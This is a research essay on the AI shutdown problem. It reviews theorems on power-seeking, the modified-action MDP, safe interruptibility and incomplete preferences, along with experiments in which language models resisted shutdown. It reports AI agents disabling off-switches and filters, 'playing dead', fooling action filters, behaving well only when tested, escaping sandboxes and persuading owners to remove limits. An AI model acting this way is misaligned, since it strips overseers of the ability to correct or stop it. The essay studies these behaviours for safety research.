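The 2021 theorem's apparent answer to that question depends on treating the reward function as the agent's goal, which Turner now considers a mistake. Under that assumption, an agent will lift the cap if it would earn more reward without it. The 2021 paper contains a strong form of the mistake, and the 2022 paper contains a milder one.

In the training methods Turner has in mind, the reward mainly determines how strongly each update reinforces what the network has just done. After a high reward, the network becomes more likely to act that way again. This often produces behaviour that scores well in training, but the procedure doesn't require the network to want reward.

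Suppose the owner sets the reward at 1 a day for basic parts and 3 a day for better ones, but trains the agent under a cap that rules out the better parts. An agent that aimed at reward would lift the cap at its first opportunity. But the trained network has only been reinforced for ordering basic parts, and it may keep ordering them. It may also have come to care about building good machines, which would give it a reason to lift the cap. The reward function is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which agent we have. Even if every developer picked a reward function at random, the share of reward functions that favour lifting the cap needn't match the share of agents that would lift it.

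Turner has also changed position on optimal policies. A critic once told Turner that thinking about them at all was misguided. For example, a human who was optimal for reproductive success would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, which doesn't help predict what people actually do. Turner disagreed at the time but later called that disagreement a serious error. Turner also blames the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers for thousands of hours misspent on power-seeking theorems.

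Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about systems that choose plans by their outcomes, for example by how many diamonds a plan will produce. On this view, the theorems are relevant to a trained agent only if it has learned a goal about outcomes, and we need another way to find out which goal it has learned.

### Goals that fit the training record

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, also distinguish training rewards from learned goals. They assume the agent learns some goal, which they represent by a reward function that may differ from the one its developers used. A goal is training-compatible if everything the trained agent does in its training states is optimal for that goal.

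An agent's behavior in training usually fits more than one goal. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level, so its behavior fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the end." When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

Training can't distinguish between goals that differ only in states the agent never visited. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal compatible with its training. They then put it in a new situation, where one action is certain to shut it down and the other actions lead to further states that it never visited in training.

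Suppose one of those states is an end state where the agent can stay forever, but the agent's goal makes shutdown optimal. Let s be the value of shutdown, which the agent collects once, and e the daily value of the end state. Let V be the number of days the agent can spend in the end state, with later days discounted. Since shutdown is optimal, s must be at least V × e, so if V is more than 1, s is larger than e. Swapping the two values gives a new goal that fits the training record just as well, because neither state appeared in training. Under this goal, the end state is worth V × s in total and shutdown is worth e, so the agent avoids shutdown.

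At γ = 0.9, V is 10 if the agent reaches the end state on the first day, and it stays above 1 for any end state the agent can reach by the 22nd day. Each end state within that range allows another swap. With n such end states, at least n training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown for every one that leads it to accept, so the probability that it accepts shutdown is at most 1/(n + 1). That maximum is 50% with one end state, 10% with nine and 1% with 99.

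The proof uses Theorem 3.6, but the unvisited states now have the opposite effect. In Montezuma's Revenge, rewards outside the first room can't redirect an agent that never leaves it. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, rewards in unvisited states don't influence the agent either, so its values for those states are left completely open. Unlike Turner and Tadepalli, who shuffle the rewards that developers provide, Krakovna and Kramar shuffle the values that the agent ends up with.

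Two further assumptions make survival more attractive. The agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model an agent in Off keeps collecting its reward. And no state has a negative value, so staying on never reduces the agent's total reward. Suppose there is one end state, the agent can reach it on the first day, γ is 0.9 and values are uniform between 0 and 1. Shutdown is then optimal for only 5% of goals, far below the 50% ceiling. If values range from −1 to 1 instead, the share rises to 50%, because staying on is now as likely to bring a lasting loss as a lasting gain. Negative values matter less when the agent has more end states to choose from. With nine, the share is well under 1% even if values can be negative, since the agent needs only one end state that it likes.

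### When training enforced the restriction

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the new situation doesn't lead back to any state the agent knows from training. This assumption fails if a restriction was in force throughout training, because an agent that complies with it stays in states it knows.

Suppose the agent trained under a cap it couldn't lift, and learned to build a drone rather than a robot arm or a printer. Its goal must rank the drone above the other two, but it could give any values to the nine outcomes beyond the cap. The simple swap no longer works, because exchanging the drone's value with that of an outcome beyond the cap may leave the drone worth less than the arm, and an agent with that goal would have built arms in training.

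When the agent first finds a cap it can lift, 75% of its training-compatible goals still favour lifting it, the same share as without training. This is because, with independent uniform values, knowing that the drone is the best of the three doesn't change the chance that the best of all twelve is one of the other nine.

In this calculation, the values of familiar and unfamiliar outcomes come from the same range, but successful training might make the familiar ones unusually attractive. If the agent values the drone at 0.9 and the nine unfamiliar outcomes still have random values between 0 and 1, lifting the cap is the better choice under 61% of goals. If the drone's value is 0.99, that share falls to 9%.

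Training has a more direct effect if the agent could have lifted the cap during training and learned not to. Suppose lifting it would have led to some of the nine outcomes, and the agent learned to build the drone under the cap instead. Its goal must then rank the drone above those outcomes too, which leaves fewer outcomes that could give it a reason to lift the cap.

| Outcomes beyond the cap that the agent learned to pass up | Training-compatible goals that favour lifting the cap |
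|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 75% |
| 3 of 9 | 50% |
| 6 of 9 | 25% |
| 9 of 9 | 0% |

An owner therefore gains more by training the agent with a cap it could lift than with one it couldn't. (If the training environment overrides attempts to lift the cap, what the agent learns depends on the learning algorithm.) But the 0% applies only to situations that training covered. An agent that learned to leave one settings page alone may have learned to respect its owner's limits, to avoid that page, or to avoid the penalty for using it. All three goals fit its training record, but they could lead to different behaviour if the agent finds a different page and expects no penalty.

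### Learning from similar cases

Most of these figures depend on the assumption that all training-compatible goals are equally likely. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this assumption is implausible. If you came across someone's unattended pet albino snake for the first time, you would hopefully walk away. It makes little difference that you could also steal the snake, kill it or use it to scare children, because you have learned from other cases that these things are wrong. If your values for unfamiliar situations were completely open, the chance that you would walk away would be at most a half and would shrink with every extra option.

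Current AI systems learn features of situations, such as what a snake is and what counts as theft, and apply them to new cases. Thorstad says a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. Likewise, an agent that has met similar situations before may work out that it should honour a new shutdown request, especially if the request is urgent and well justified. Belrose and Pope's objection about overfitting has the same form.

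Thorstad accepts that models are imperfect in unfamiliar situations and that training may include too few shutdown requests. That would be a reason to worry, but it is a separate argument from the theorem.

Krakovna and Kramar call equal likelihood a simplifying assumption and hope that others will relax it. It is hard to know what should replace it. The agent in CoinRun learned a feature and applied it to a new case, but it was the wrong feature. A purchasing agent trained under a cap that could not be lifted might learn to buy the best parts it can, or to buy the best parts its owner allows. Both goals are simple and fit everything it did in training.

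If there is a 30% chance that the agent learned the first goal, there is about a 30% chance that it lifts the cap, and adding more outcomes beyond the cap hardly changes this. If each new outcome instead had an independent random value, adding more would push the chance towards 100%. Thorstad's criticism therefore removes the link between the number of options and the probability of resistance, but it doesn't show that the probability is low. It should be much more reassuring to an owner who has trained the agent on many removable restrictions than to one whose agent has never encountered any.

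### Small changes to the environment

While Krakovna and Kramar's agent faces a situation where everything is new, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one environment will also accept it in a similar one.

Shutdown can be modeled as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave. Two environments can be compared by measuring the distance between their states. Two states are close if they give similar rewards and taking the same action in each leads to states that are also close.

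Suppose that, in the original environment, every policy within a certain margin of optimal reaches a safe state in at most 10 steps on average. Gunter and colleagues prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within half that margin takes at most 11. So a tiny change to the environment can't turn a near-optimal agent that soon shuts down into one that never does, provided that no other state closely resembles a safe one.

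Their counterexample shows why this condition is necessary. They replace the shutdown state with one that gives the agent a very small chance of becoming active again at each step. If the chance is one in a thousand, the agent waits 1,000 steps on average and then resumes its work. The new environment is very close to the old one by their measure, yet near-optimal agents never truly shut down. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead", after similar behaviour by digital organisms in evolution experiments.

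They also list several weaknesses in the result. The permitted change may be too small to be useful, and an agent that eventually shuts down may resist for a while first. An environment can also meet their definition of safety by accident. For example, if every action carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of shutdown, every agent shuts down within 1,000 steps on average, whatever it is trying to do. The result also requires a known reward function, so it offers no protection against an agent that has learned the wrong goal.

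Another obstacle is that the theorem requires a state the agent can't leave, and under most restrictions the agent could still leave its state, for example by lifting its cap tomorrow. The theorem could cover a permanent cap, but the counterexample applies there too. A cap with a one-in-a-thousand chance of lapsing each day is very close to a permanent one, yet a patient agent can expect to be free of it eventually.

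A second result, from Gunter and colleagues, limits how fast a language model's probability of shutdown can fall as its input changes. It relies on the fact that a small change to the numerical representation of the input can change the output only by a limited amount. The result's usefulness depends on what counts as a small change, because adding a sentence or two to a model's instructions can greatly alter its response to shutdown.

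### How language models respond to shutdown

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad's description of the experiment, a model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

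Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the prompt included an explanation that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, and to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Thorstad suggests that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

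In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind looked for the cause in a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted the model as compliant only if it accepted shutdown immediately, a stricter standard than Schlatter and colleagues used. Each figure in the table comes from 1,000 episodes.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
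|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance warning of shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown has priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| Shutdown has priority, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

With the same clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 episodes. (Even with no failures in 1,000 episodes, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%.)

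When Gemini failed to comply despite a warning, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or at least saving its progress. In 89% of these cases, the reasoning also included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind's researchers conclude that conflicting instructions are a simpler explanation than a survival drive, although they don't rule out a mild preference for staying on.

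One commenter objected that avoiding shutdown in order to finish a task is exactly what instrumental convergence predicts. On this view, clear instructions give the model a stronger reason to comply, but its reason to stay on remains. One of the researchers replied that the experiment fitted the narrow claim that a model will avoid shutdown when shutdown would stop it from doing its current task. The researcher thought it provided no evidence for the general claim that training makes models try to preserve themselves whatever the task. The commenter answered that the general tendency is just the narrow reasoning applied to many tasks.

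The last row of the table is the most useful for testing the theorems. A model whose only goal is to finish its maths problems has no reason to stay on afterwards. But if its goal were a random draw from the training-compatible set, staying on would probably still serve that goal, because the model could reach many more states while running than after shutdown. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini complied every time. Either their goals are nothing like a random draw, or the situation was familiar enough from training that Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions don't hold. Both possibilities count against using the theorem to predict what these models will do, though neither refutes it, because its conclusion depends on those assumptions.

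High rates of resistance can't confirm the theorem either. With nine end states, Krakovna and Kramar's result gives at least a 90% chance that an agent will avoid shutdown, and o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted at about that rate. But the 90% is a share of possible goals, while the experimental rates come from giving the same model the same instructions many times. Testing thirteen models also isn't equivalent to sampling thirteen random goals, because their developers train them on similar text for similar purposes.

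The experiments show something like retargetability, with the instructions as the parameter. A change of wording reduced o3's resistance from about nine times in ten to once in fifty, but here the people writing the instructions used the wording to make the model accept shutdown. The experiments don't show whether most possible instructions would lead to resistance, because the researchers chose a handful of prompts to find out what made a difference.

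Restrictions short of shutdown also provide some evidence, including sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running software. Anthropic reported fewer sandbox escapes by its model Claude Mythos 5.2 in controlled tests, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. If the sandbox put roughly the same outcomes off limits as in earlier tests, the number of those outcomes can't explain the drop, and a difference in training is a more likely cause.

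We could test the count directly by training many agents on shuffled versions of the same goal and recording how many disable a restriction. This could show whether the training method is retargetable in the way the theorem requires. To predict what a company's agents will do, we would still need to know which goals that company's training tends to produce.

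## Restrictions that override the agent's actions

Suppose the workshop's payment software turns the agent's orders for lasers into orders for motors. Learning algorithms differ in how they handle this mismatch between what the agent chooses and what happens. With the same environment and reward, some produce agents that act as if the software weren't there, while others produce agents that switch it off.

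The modified-action MDP represents an override as a rule, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. Langlois and Everitt, who introduced the model in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, call π the virtual policy and the pattern of executed actions the empirical policy. For a simple filter, the rule removes the forbidden actions and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. The rule can also depend on what the agent would do in other states, so it can represent a supervisor who stops an agent because of how it would behave in a test. The transitions of an ordinary MDP can't express this, because they depend only on the current state and action.

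### One filter, two algorithms

Suppose the agent starts each morning with the filter on. It can leave the filter on, or lose 2 points by switching it off for the day. In the afternoon it orders either a laser, worth 10 points, or a motor, worth 4. While the filter is on, it changes nine out of ten laser orders to motor orders and lets the tenth through.

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard algorithms that keep a table estimating the total future reward for each action in each state. After each step, both move the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus an estimate of the reward that will follow. Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state for this second part, while Sarsa uses the estimate for the action actually taken there.

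If the training software records executed actions, both algorithms learn that a laser is worth 10 and a motor 4, so both agents try to order a laser every afternoon. They differ in the morning. Q-learning assumes that a laser will follow, so it values leaving the filter on at 10 and switching it off at 8. It leaves the filter on, usually gets a motor, and earns an average of 4.6 points a day. Sarsa uses the order that actually goes through, which is a motor nine times out of ten. It values leaving the filter on at 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6 and switching it off at 8, so it switches the filter off. (These figures leave out the random actions that both algorithms take to explore.)

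Whether Q-learning is indifferent to the filter depends on what the training software records. If the payment software doesn't report the swap, the training software records that the agent ordered a laser and usually got 4 points for it. Q-learning then values a laser order under the filter at 4.6, and it switches the filter off, as Sarsa does. Langlois and Everitt describe the same effect. If an override depends only on what the agent would do in its current state, developers can record the intended action and treat the override as part of the environment, and Q-learning will take the override into account.

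The filter also has to let some laser orders through for the agent to learn to leave it on. If it blocks them all, the agent never executes one with the filter on, and Q-learning's estimate for that action stays at its initial value. If that value is 0, the best order under the filter seems to be a motor, worth 4, so the agent learns to switch the filter off to get 8.

### Where each algorithm ends up

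In an ordinary MDP, these algorithms all aim at an optimal policy. With overrides, they aim at different policies.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the values of the optimal policy for the environment without overrides. This holds for any override rule, even one that depends on the policy, as long as training keeps executing every action in every state. The equation Q-learning solves contains the rewards, the transitions and the best next action, but not the override rule P_A, so the rule has no effect on the solution.

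Sarsa can be extended to overrides in two ways. Virtual Sarsa updates its values using a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if the supervisor then replaces that action. It converges to the same values as Q-learning, as long as its random exploration also falls to zero over time. Empirical Sarsa, the version in the workshop example, uses the executed action instead. Its values account for later overrides but not for the one that might replace the action it is choosing now.

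This combination may have no stable solution. In Langlois and Everitt's counterexample, the supervisor replaces an action only if the agent is certain to choose it. The action looks best until the agent settles on it, and then the override makes it look worse than an alternative. When a solution exists, empirical Sarsa converges to it under similar conditions on exploration.

Evolution strategies are simpler. They try many policies and favour those that earn more total reward, without modelling how the reward came about. They therefore search for the policy that earns the most with the overrides in place, although the search can get stuck before finding it.

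An agent can avoid overrides by changing its situation, for example by disabling an off-switch or hiding from the supervisor. It can also change its own policy so that the supervisor has no reason to step in, as a neural network might if it came to look harmless to someone inspecting it. Evolution strategies can learn both kinds of avoidance, empirical Sarsa can learn only the first, and Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learn neither. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a trained action filter.

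### Testing the predictions

To test the theory, Langlois and Everitt built a small environment in which an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. One time in ten, it ends up in the one it didn't choose. Completing the task properly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3. Whenever the agent is about to act in reality, a supervisor simulates it first. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real one to abort, and the agent loses 3 points. They trained each algorithm 100 times for 10 million steps, and every run of the same algorithm produced the same policy.

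They also used two gridworlds, simple environments where an agent moves between squares towards a goal. In one, the agent has to cross a square where an off-switch has a 50% chance of stopping it for good, unless it first presses a button that disables the switch. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, but random moves, mostly away from the goal, then replace 90% of its actions. The average rewards in the table follow from the final policies in the simulation task.

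| Algorithm | Task it chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off-switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

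The evolution strategy behaved properly in the test but exploited the flaw outside it. Completing the task properly every time would have earned a reward of only 1.8. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward are probably the best in this case, because the supervisor constantly catches them and can see that something is wrong with the reward function.

The whisky results show the downside of ignoring overrides. An agent that doesn't account for a supervisor replacing its actions also doesn't account for damage that has the same effect.

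Leike and colleagues, who designed the gridworlds, suggested that an algorithm takes overrides into account if it learns the value of the policy it is following. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it learns about its own policy and still ignores overrides.

### What this does to the count of goals

In the workshop example, the two agents have the same environment, filter and reward, but only one removes the filter. So we can't predict whether an agent would act against an override without knowing how its training algorithm handles overridden actions, even if we know the layout of the environment and the exact distribution of goals.

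In the earlier count, 88% of goals over sequences of orders favoured disabling the action filter, because it cuts the possible sequences from 64 to 8. But if Q-learning has converged and the conditions of the proof hold, the agent acts as if all 64 sequences were available whether or not the filter is on, so none of these goals would lead it to accept even a small penalty to disable the filter. The training procedure isn't retargetable in this respect, since no reshuffling of the rewards for orders makes the agent accept a penalty to remove the filter.

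This is weaker than respect for the filter, though. If the agent loses no points by switching the filter off, the two choices tie. If it gains a point, say because the same setting also unlocks a discount, the agent switches the filter off.

### Safely interruptible agents

The idea of training an agent to ignore overrides goes back to 2016, when Orseau and Armstrong asked in *Safely Interruptible Agents* how people could interrupt a robot during training without teaching it to avoid interruptions. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting a box inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns an average of 0.5 per box, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner wanted the boxes carried in.

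"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy instead of an event in its environment. A learner is safely interruptible if it ends up acting as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. More exactly, for any rule for when to interrupt it and any behaviour to impose on it, there must be a schedule that raises the probability of an interruption taking effect towards 1 and still lets the learner's own policy become as good as the optimal uninterrupted policy from the same point onwards.

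The probability has to start below 1 because the learner needs to keep trying every action, which is also why the workshop's filter had to leak. For Q-learning, one schedule that works is to let interruptions fail with probability c/log t at step t, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, about 7% of interruptions still fail after a million steps, and with c = 0.01, fewer than one in a thousand do.

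Q-learning has this property. Ordinary Sarsa lacks it, but Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change that makes Sarsa equivalent to virtual Sarsa. They also prove that a weaker version of the property, in which the shortfall disappears only on average over time, holds for an idealized agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run this agent, but they offer it as a counterexample to the view, which they attribute to Omohundro and Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward.

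The result is a valid counterexample because it shows that great ability at earning reward doesn't by itself make an agent resist interruption. It doesn't establish how common agents that don't resist will be. The proof also assumes that the interruption mechanism is part of the agent, and the paper assumes that the designers have chosen a correct reward function.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether algorithms that search directly for good policies could easily be made safely interruptible. Evolution strategies are algorithms of this kind. Langlois and Everitt tested an unmodified one, and it disabled its off-switch. Orseau and Armstrong also left open the case of scheduled interruptions, such as an hour's shutdown every night at 2 a.m. The owner wants the robot to finish or secure its work beforehand, which it can't do if it acts as though the shutdown will never come.

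### Neural networks and finite training

All these convergence results describe behaviour after unlimited training, and those for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume a separate table entry for every action in every state. Behaviour can differ before then. In the off-switch gridworld, individual runs of virtual Sarsa fluctuated between strategies, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

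Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probability of each action according to how well it turned out. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, with a supervisor that favoured whichever actions the agent was least likely to choose. REINFORCE learned a policy that differed from those of all the other algorithms, and they left a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

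*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) extends the modified-action model to agents that see only part of their surroundings and must rely on memory. Conrad, Panda and colleagues trained a simulated drone with PPO, a more recent policy-gradient method. They gave no credit or blame to choices that a supervisor overrode, but still used the overridden steps to estimate how much reward each situation leads to. An action shortly before an override can therefore be blamed for reward lost during it, which could teach an agent to avoid overrides, as empirical Sarsa does. The experiment doesn't test this, because the overrides in training came at random times that the drone couldn't influence.

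It does show another disadvantage of ignoring overrides. In 15% of paired simulations, a standard drone collided after regaining control, although its uninterrupted counterpart did not. This was partly because the supervisor's manoeuvres had distorted the drone's memory, and wiping that memory made things worse. When Conrad and colleagues redesigned the network to process a signal showing which of its actions had been overridden, the figure fell to between 4% and 6%. The same signal might help an agent learn what triggers an override, if its own behaviour affected whether it was overridden.

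Some developers want agents to avoid interventions, since an intervention usually means that the agent has done something wrong. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lander trained only to avoid them. A supervisor stopped the lander whenever it came down too fast near the ground, and it learned to stay away from the ground altogether. Similarly, a purchasing agent trained only to avoid blocked orders could succeed by buying permitted parts, buying nothing or switching off the filter. Pronovost and colleagues got better results by also keeping the agent close to an earlier policy that was already somewhat competent at the task. In the workshop, this would protect the filter only if the earlier policy left it on.

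### Agents that know about their overseer

The learners above discover an override only through its effect on reward. But a language model trained with any algorithm might read about the filter in the payment software's manual and plan around it.

Designers could try to make a planning agent ignore an override by having it assume that the override will never happen. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, explain how this can go wrong with an off-button. An agent that plans as if the button did nothing has no reason to protect itself from the button. But if the agent learns that its operator expects the button to work, and would scrap the agent otherwise, it may pretend to be switched off. Pretending would lose it reward, so it may also try to persuade people not to press the button, or seek power to stop them.

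Ebtekar and Cohen's own design also plans as if it will never give up control, but an internal trigger makes it hand control to a trusted mentor when its expected reward falls to −1 or below. The agent's actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its expected reward can fall that low because it considers a huge loss, −L, possible in unfamiliar situations. They prove that if L is large enough, the planner never causes an event of a given kind before a mentor does. So if no mentor ever disables the filter, neither does the planner. The required L doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that can recognize the event, and again no computer could run the idealized agent in the proof.

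*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends placing shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as system-level privileges that the agent can't tamper with. This would keep the workshop's agent from switching off the filter, whichever algorithm had trained the agent, but an agent could still persuade its owner to switch the filter off. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that an agent might build a successor without the override, and a mentor who took control of the original agent might then be unable to stop the successor.

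## Results that need no distribution over goals

An agent that knows its owner can override it may prefer the outcome with the override or the outcome without it. Several results start from such a preference and work out what the agent will do. They apply to one agent at a time, so they need no assumption about how common its goal is. The free-removal result needed no such assumption either, but it showed only that removing a restriction never leaves an agent worse off. The results here reach stronger conclusions, which don't all support the same answer.

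### Prevent, leave or cause

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers an agent with a shutdown button that someone may press at the next step. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it. Suppose the workshop's owner will press the button with probability 30% if the agent leaves it alone, 10% if the agent hides the remote control and 90% if the agent annoys the owner. The agent's choice changes only the probability of a press, not what follows if the button is pressed or if it isn't.

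Thornley assumes six things about the agent:

1. Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. It predicts what it would do or get at the next step, with and without a press, and judges its present actions by those predictions.
3. It doesn't care whether it tried to influence the button. Two histories that differ only in this respect are equally good to it.
4. It doesn't care how probability is divided between outcomes that it considers equally good.
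5. Its preferences are transitive, so if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
6. If it prefers one prospect to another, it prefers a higher chance of getting the better one instead of the worse one, and vice versa.

Let P be the agent's prospect if the owner presses the button and U its prospect if the owner doesn't. By the third and fourth assumptions, P is equally good whichever action led to it, and the same is true of U. By the second, the agent treats each action as a gamble between P and U. The chance of P is 30% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it hides the remote control to prevent the press, and 90% if it annoys the owner to cause the press. If the agent prefers U to P, the sixth assumption implies that it prefers the gamble with the lowest chance of P, so it hides the remote control. If it prefers P, it annoys the owner.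 The proof uses the other two assumptions to combine these comparisons.

The result holds however slight the preference is, because in this model the agent gives up nothing by influencing the button. We can't infer from this which preference the agent has, or whether it has one.

Thornley proves a second theorem to show that useful agents will often have a preference between a short life and a long one. It adds the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that the agent either prefers one of any two prospects or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose an agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer when the lives are the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them. For example, if a short life with three facts is exactly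 as good as a long life with two, the short life must be worse than a long life with three.

Designers could try to make an agent exactly indifferent to shutdown by rewarding it for accepting shutdown. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a simple version, in which an agent that reaches the point of shutdown receives the reward it would have expected from continuing. The agent may still have a reason to avoid reaching that point. For example, it would take the shutdown button apart if it could put the parts to slightly better use.

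### An aversion to touching the button

The third assumption is the easiest to imagine an owner training away. Suppose the agent values U at 50 points and P at 20. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 41 points on average, and preventing the press is worth 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = 47. An agent that dislikes interfering with the button by more than 6 points will leave it alone, although it would still prefer to stay on. The theorem no longer applies, because the agent now ranks a history in which it interfered below an otherwise identical one in which it didn't.

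A practical loss of more than 6 points would have the same effect. Thornley's third theorem shows why an owner can't count on such losses. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and a day without discoveries makes no difference to it. It will give up 50 facts today to avoid being shut down before it can discover 101 tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more, and an agent with no patience would be of little use.

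Thornley worries that a trained aversion may be too narrow or too weak. An agent that has learned not to block someone's path to the button might still use misleading arguments, build a decoy button or get another agent to do the blocking. An aversion worth 6 points would be just strong enough in the example, but if the agent later finds an opportunity that makes staying on worth 500 points, it gains 96 points by preventing the press.

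These are good reasons not to rely on an aversion alone, but they don't show that training an aversion usually fails. A spending cap has the same problem with narrowness, because "getting around the cap" could include splitting an order between two accounts or persuading a supplier to bill later.

### Being asked to stop

Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it picks up on a walk, but when asked to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it and does. Before anyone has asked it for anything, Thornley's agent compares what happens if its shutdown button is pressed with what happens if it isn't. Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step at which a person can ask the agent to shut down.

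An urgent request from the owner to stop can change what the purchasing agent expects. The agent may conclude that staying on has a one-in-four chance of leading to a disaster worth −100 points. Staying on is then worth 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, less than the 20 points for shutting down. All six assumptions still hold, but now they imply that the agent will help bring about its own shutdown.

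Hiding the remote control after the owner has asked for it is also disobedient, and an agent that respects people's wishes will count that against hiding it. Such an agent violates the third assumption once the owner has made the request, even if it doesn't object to touching buttons in general.

Both replies depend on the agent's goal. An agent that cares only about how many drones it builds will learn from the request only what the request implies about drones, and the owner's disaster may not involve any. Thorstad accepts that an agent with little concern for human preferences could resist, but argues that anyone who expects a catastrophe has to defend separately the assumption that agents will care so little. An agent can be imperfectly obedient without being so indifferent that it ignores an emphatic warning of disaster.

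This argument is more persuasive about catastrophes than about spending caps. An agent could care enough about people to heed a warning of disaster but too little about a $1,000 limit to leave it in place. A cap is also weaker evidence than an urgent request, since the owner may have set it months ago, before prices rose.

### Preferences with gaps

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes giving up completeness. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Numbers can't represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same number as both kinds of mint. Thornley defines lacking a preference between two options as choosing between them at random.

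The proposal is to train agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent prefers a month with 50 parts to a month with 40, but has no preference between a month with 50 parts and a day with 5. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It acts as though it were certain that it couldn't change the chance of being shut down.

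Suppose the agent could have bought one more part in the time it takes to hide the remote control. If it leaves the remote alone, it gets 5 parts if the owner presses the button and 50 otherwise. If it hides the remote, it gets 4 or 49. With the same chances of a press as before, an ordinary agent expects 36.5 parts from leaving the remote and 44.5 from hiding it, so it hides it. Thornley's agent compares 5 with 4 and 50 with 49, and it leaves the remote alone because that is better in both cases. The same reasoning holds even if the agent's goal is one nobody wanted, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

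Thornley suggests training such agents by lowering their reward when they repeatedly choose lives of the same length, and preventing them from observing or remembering which lengths they chose before. Their best strategy is then to choose at random. Thornley and colleagues found that this worked well for some simple learning agents. Random choice may also be easier to train than an aversion to resisting shutdown, because the agent doesn't have to learn what people count as resistance.

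A common objection to incomplete preferences is that a series of trades can leave an agent paying for something it could have had for free. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but engineers only need it to be possible to build an agent that does it.

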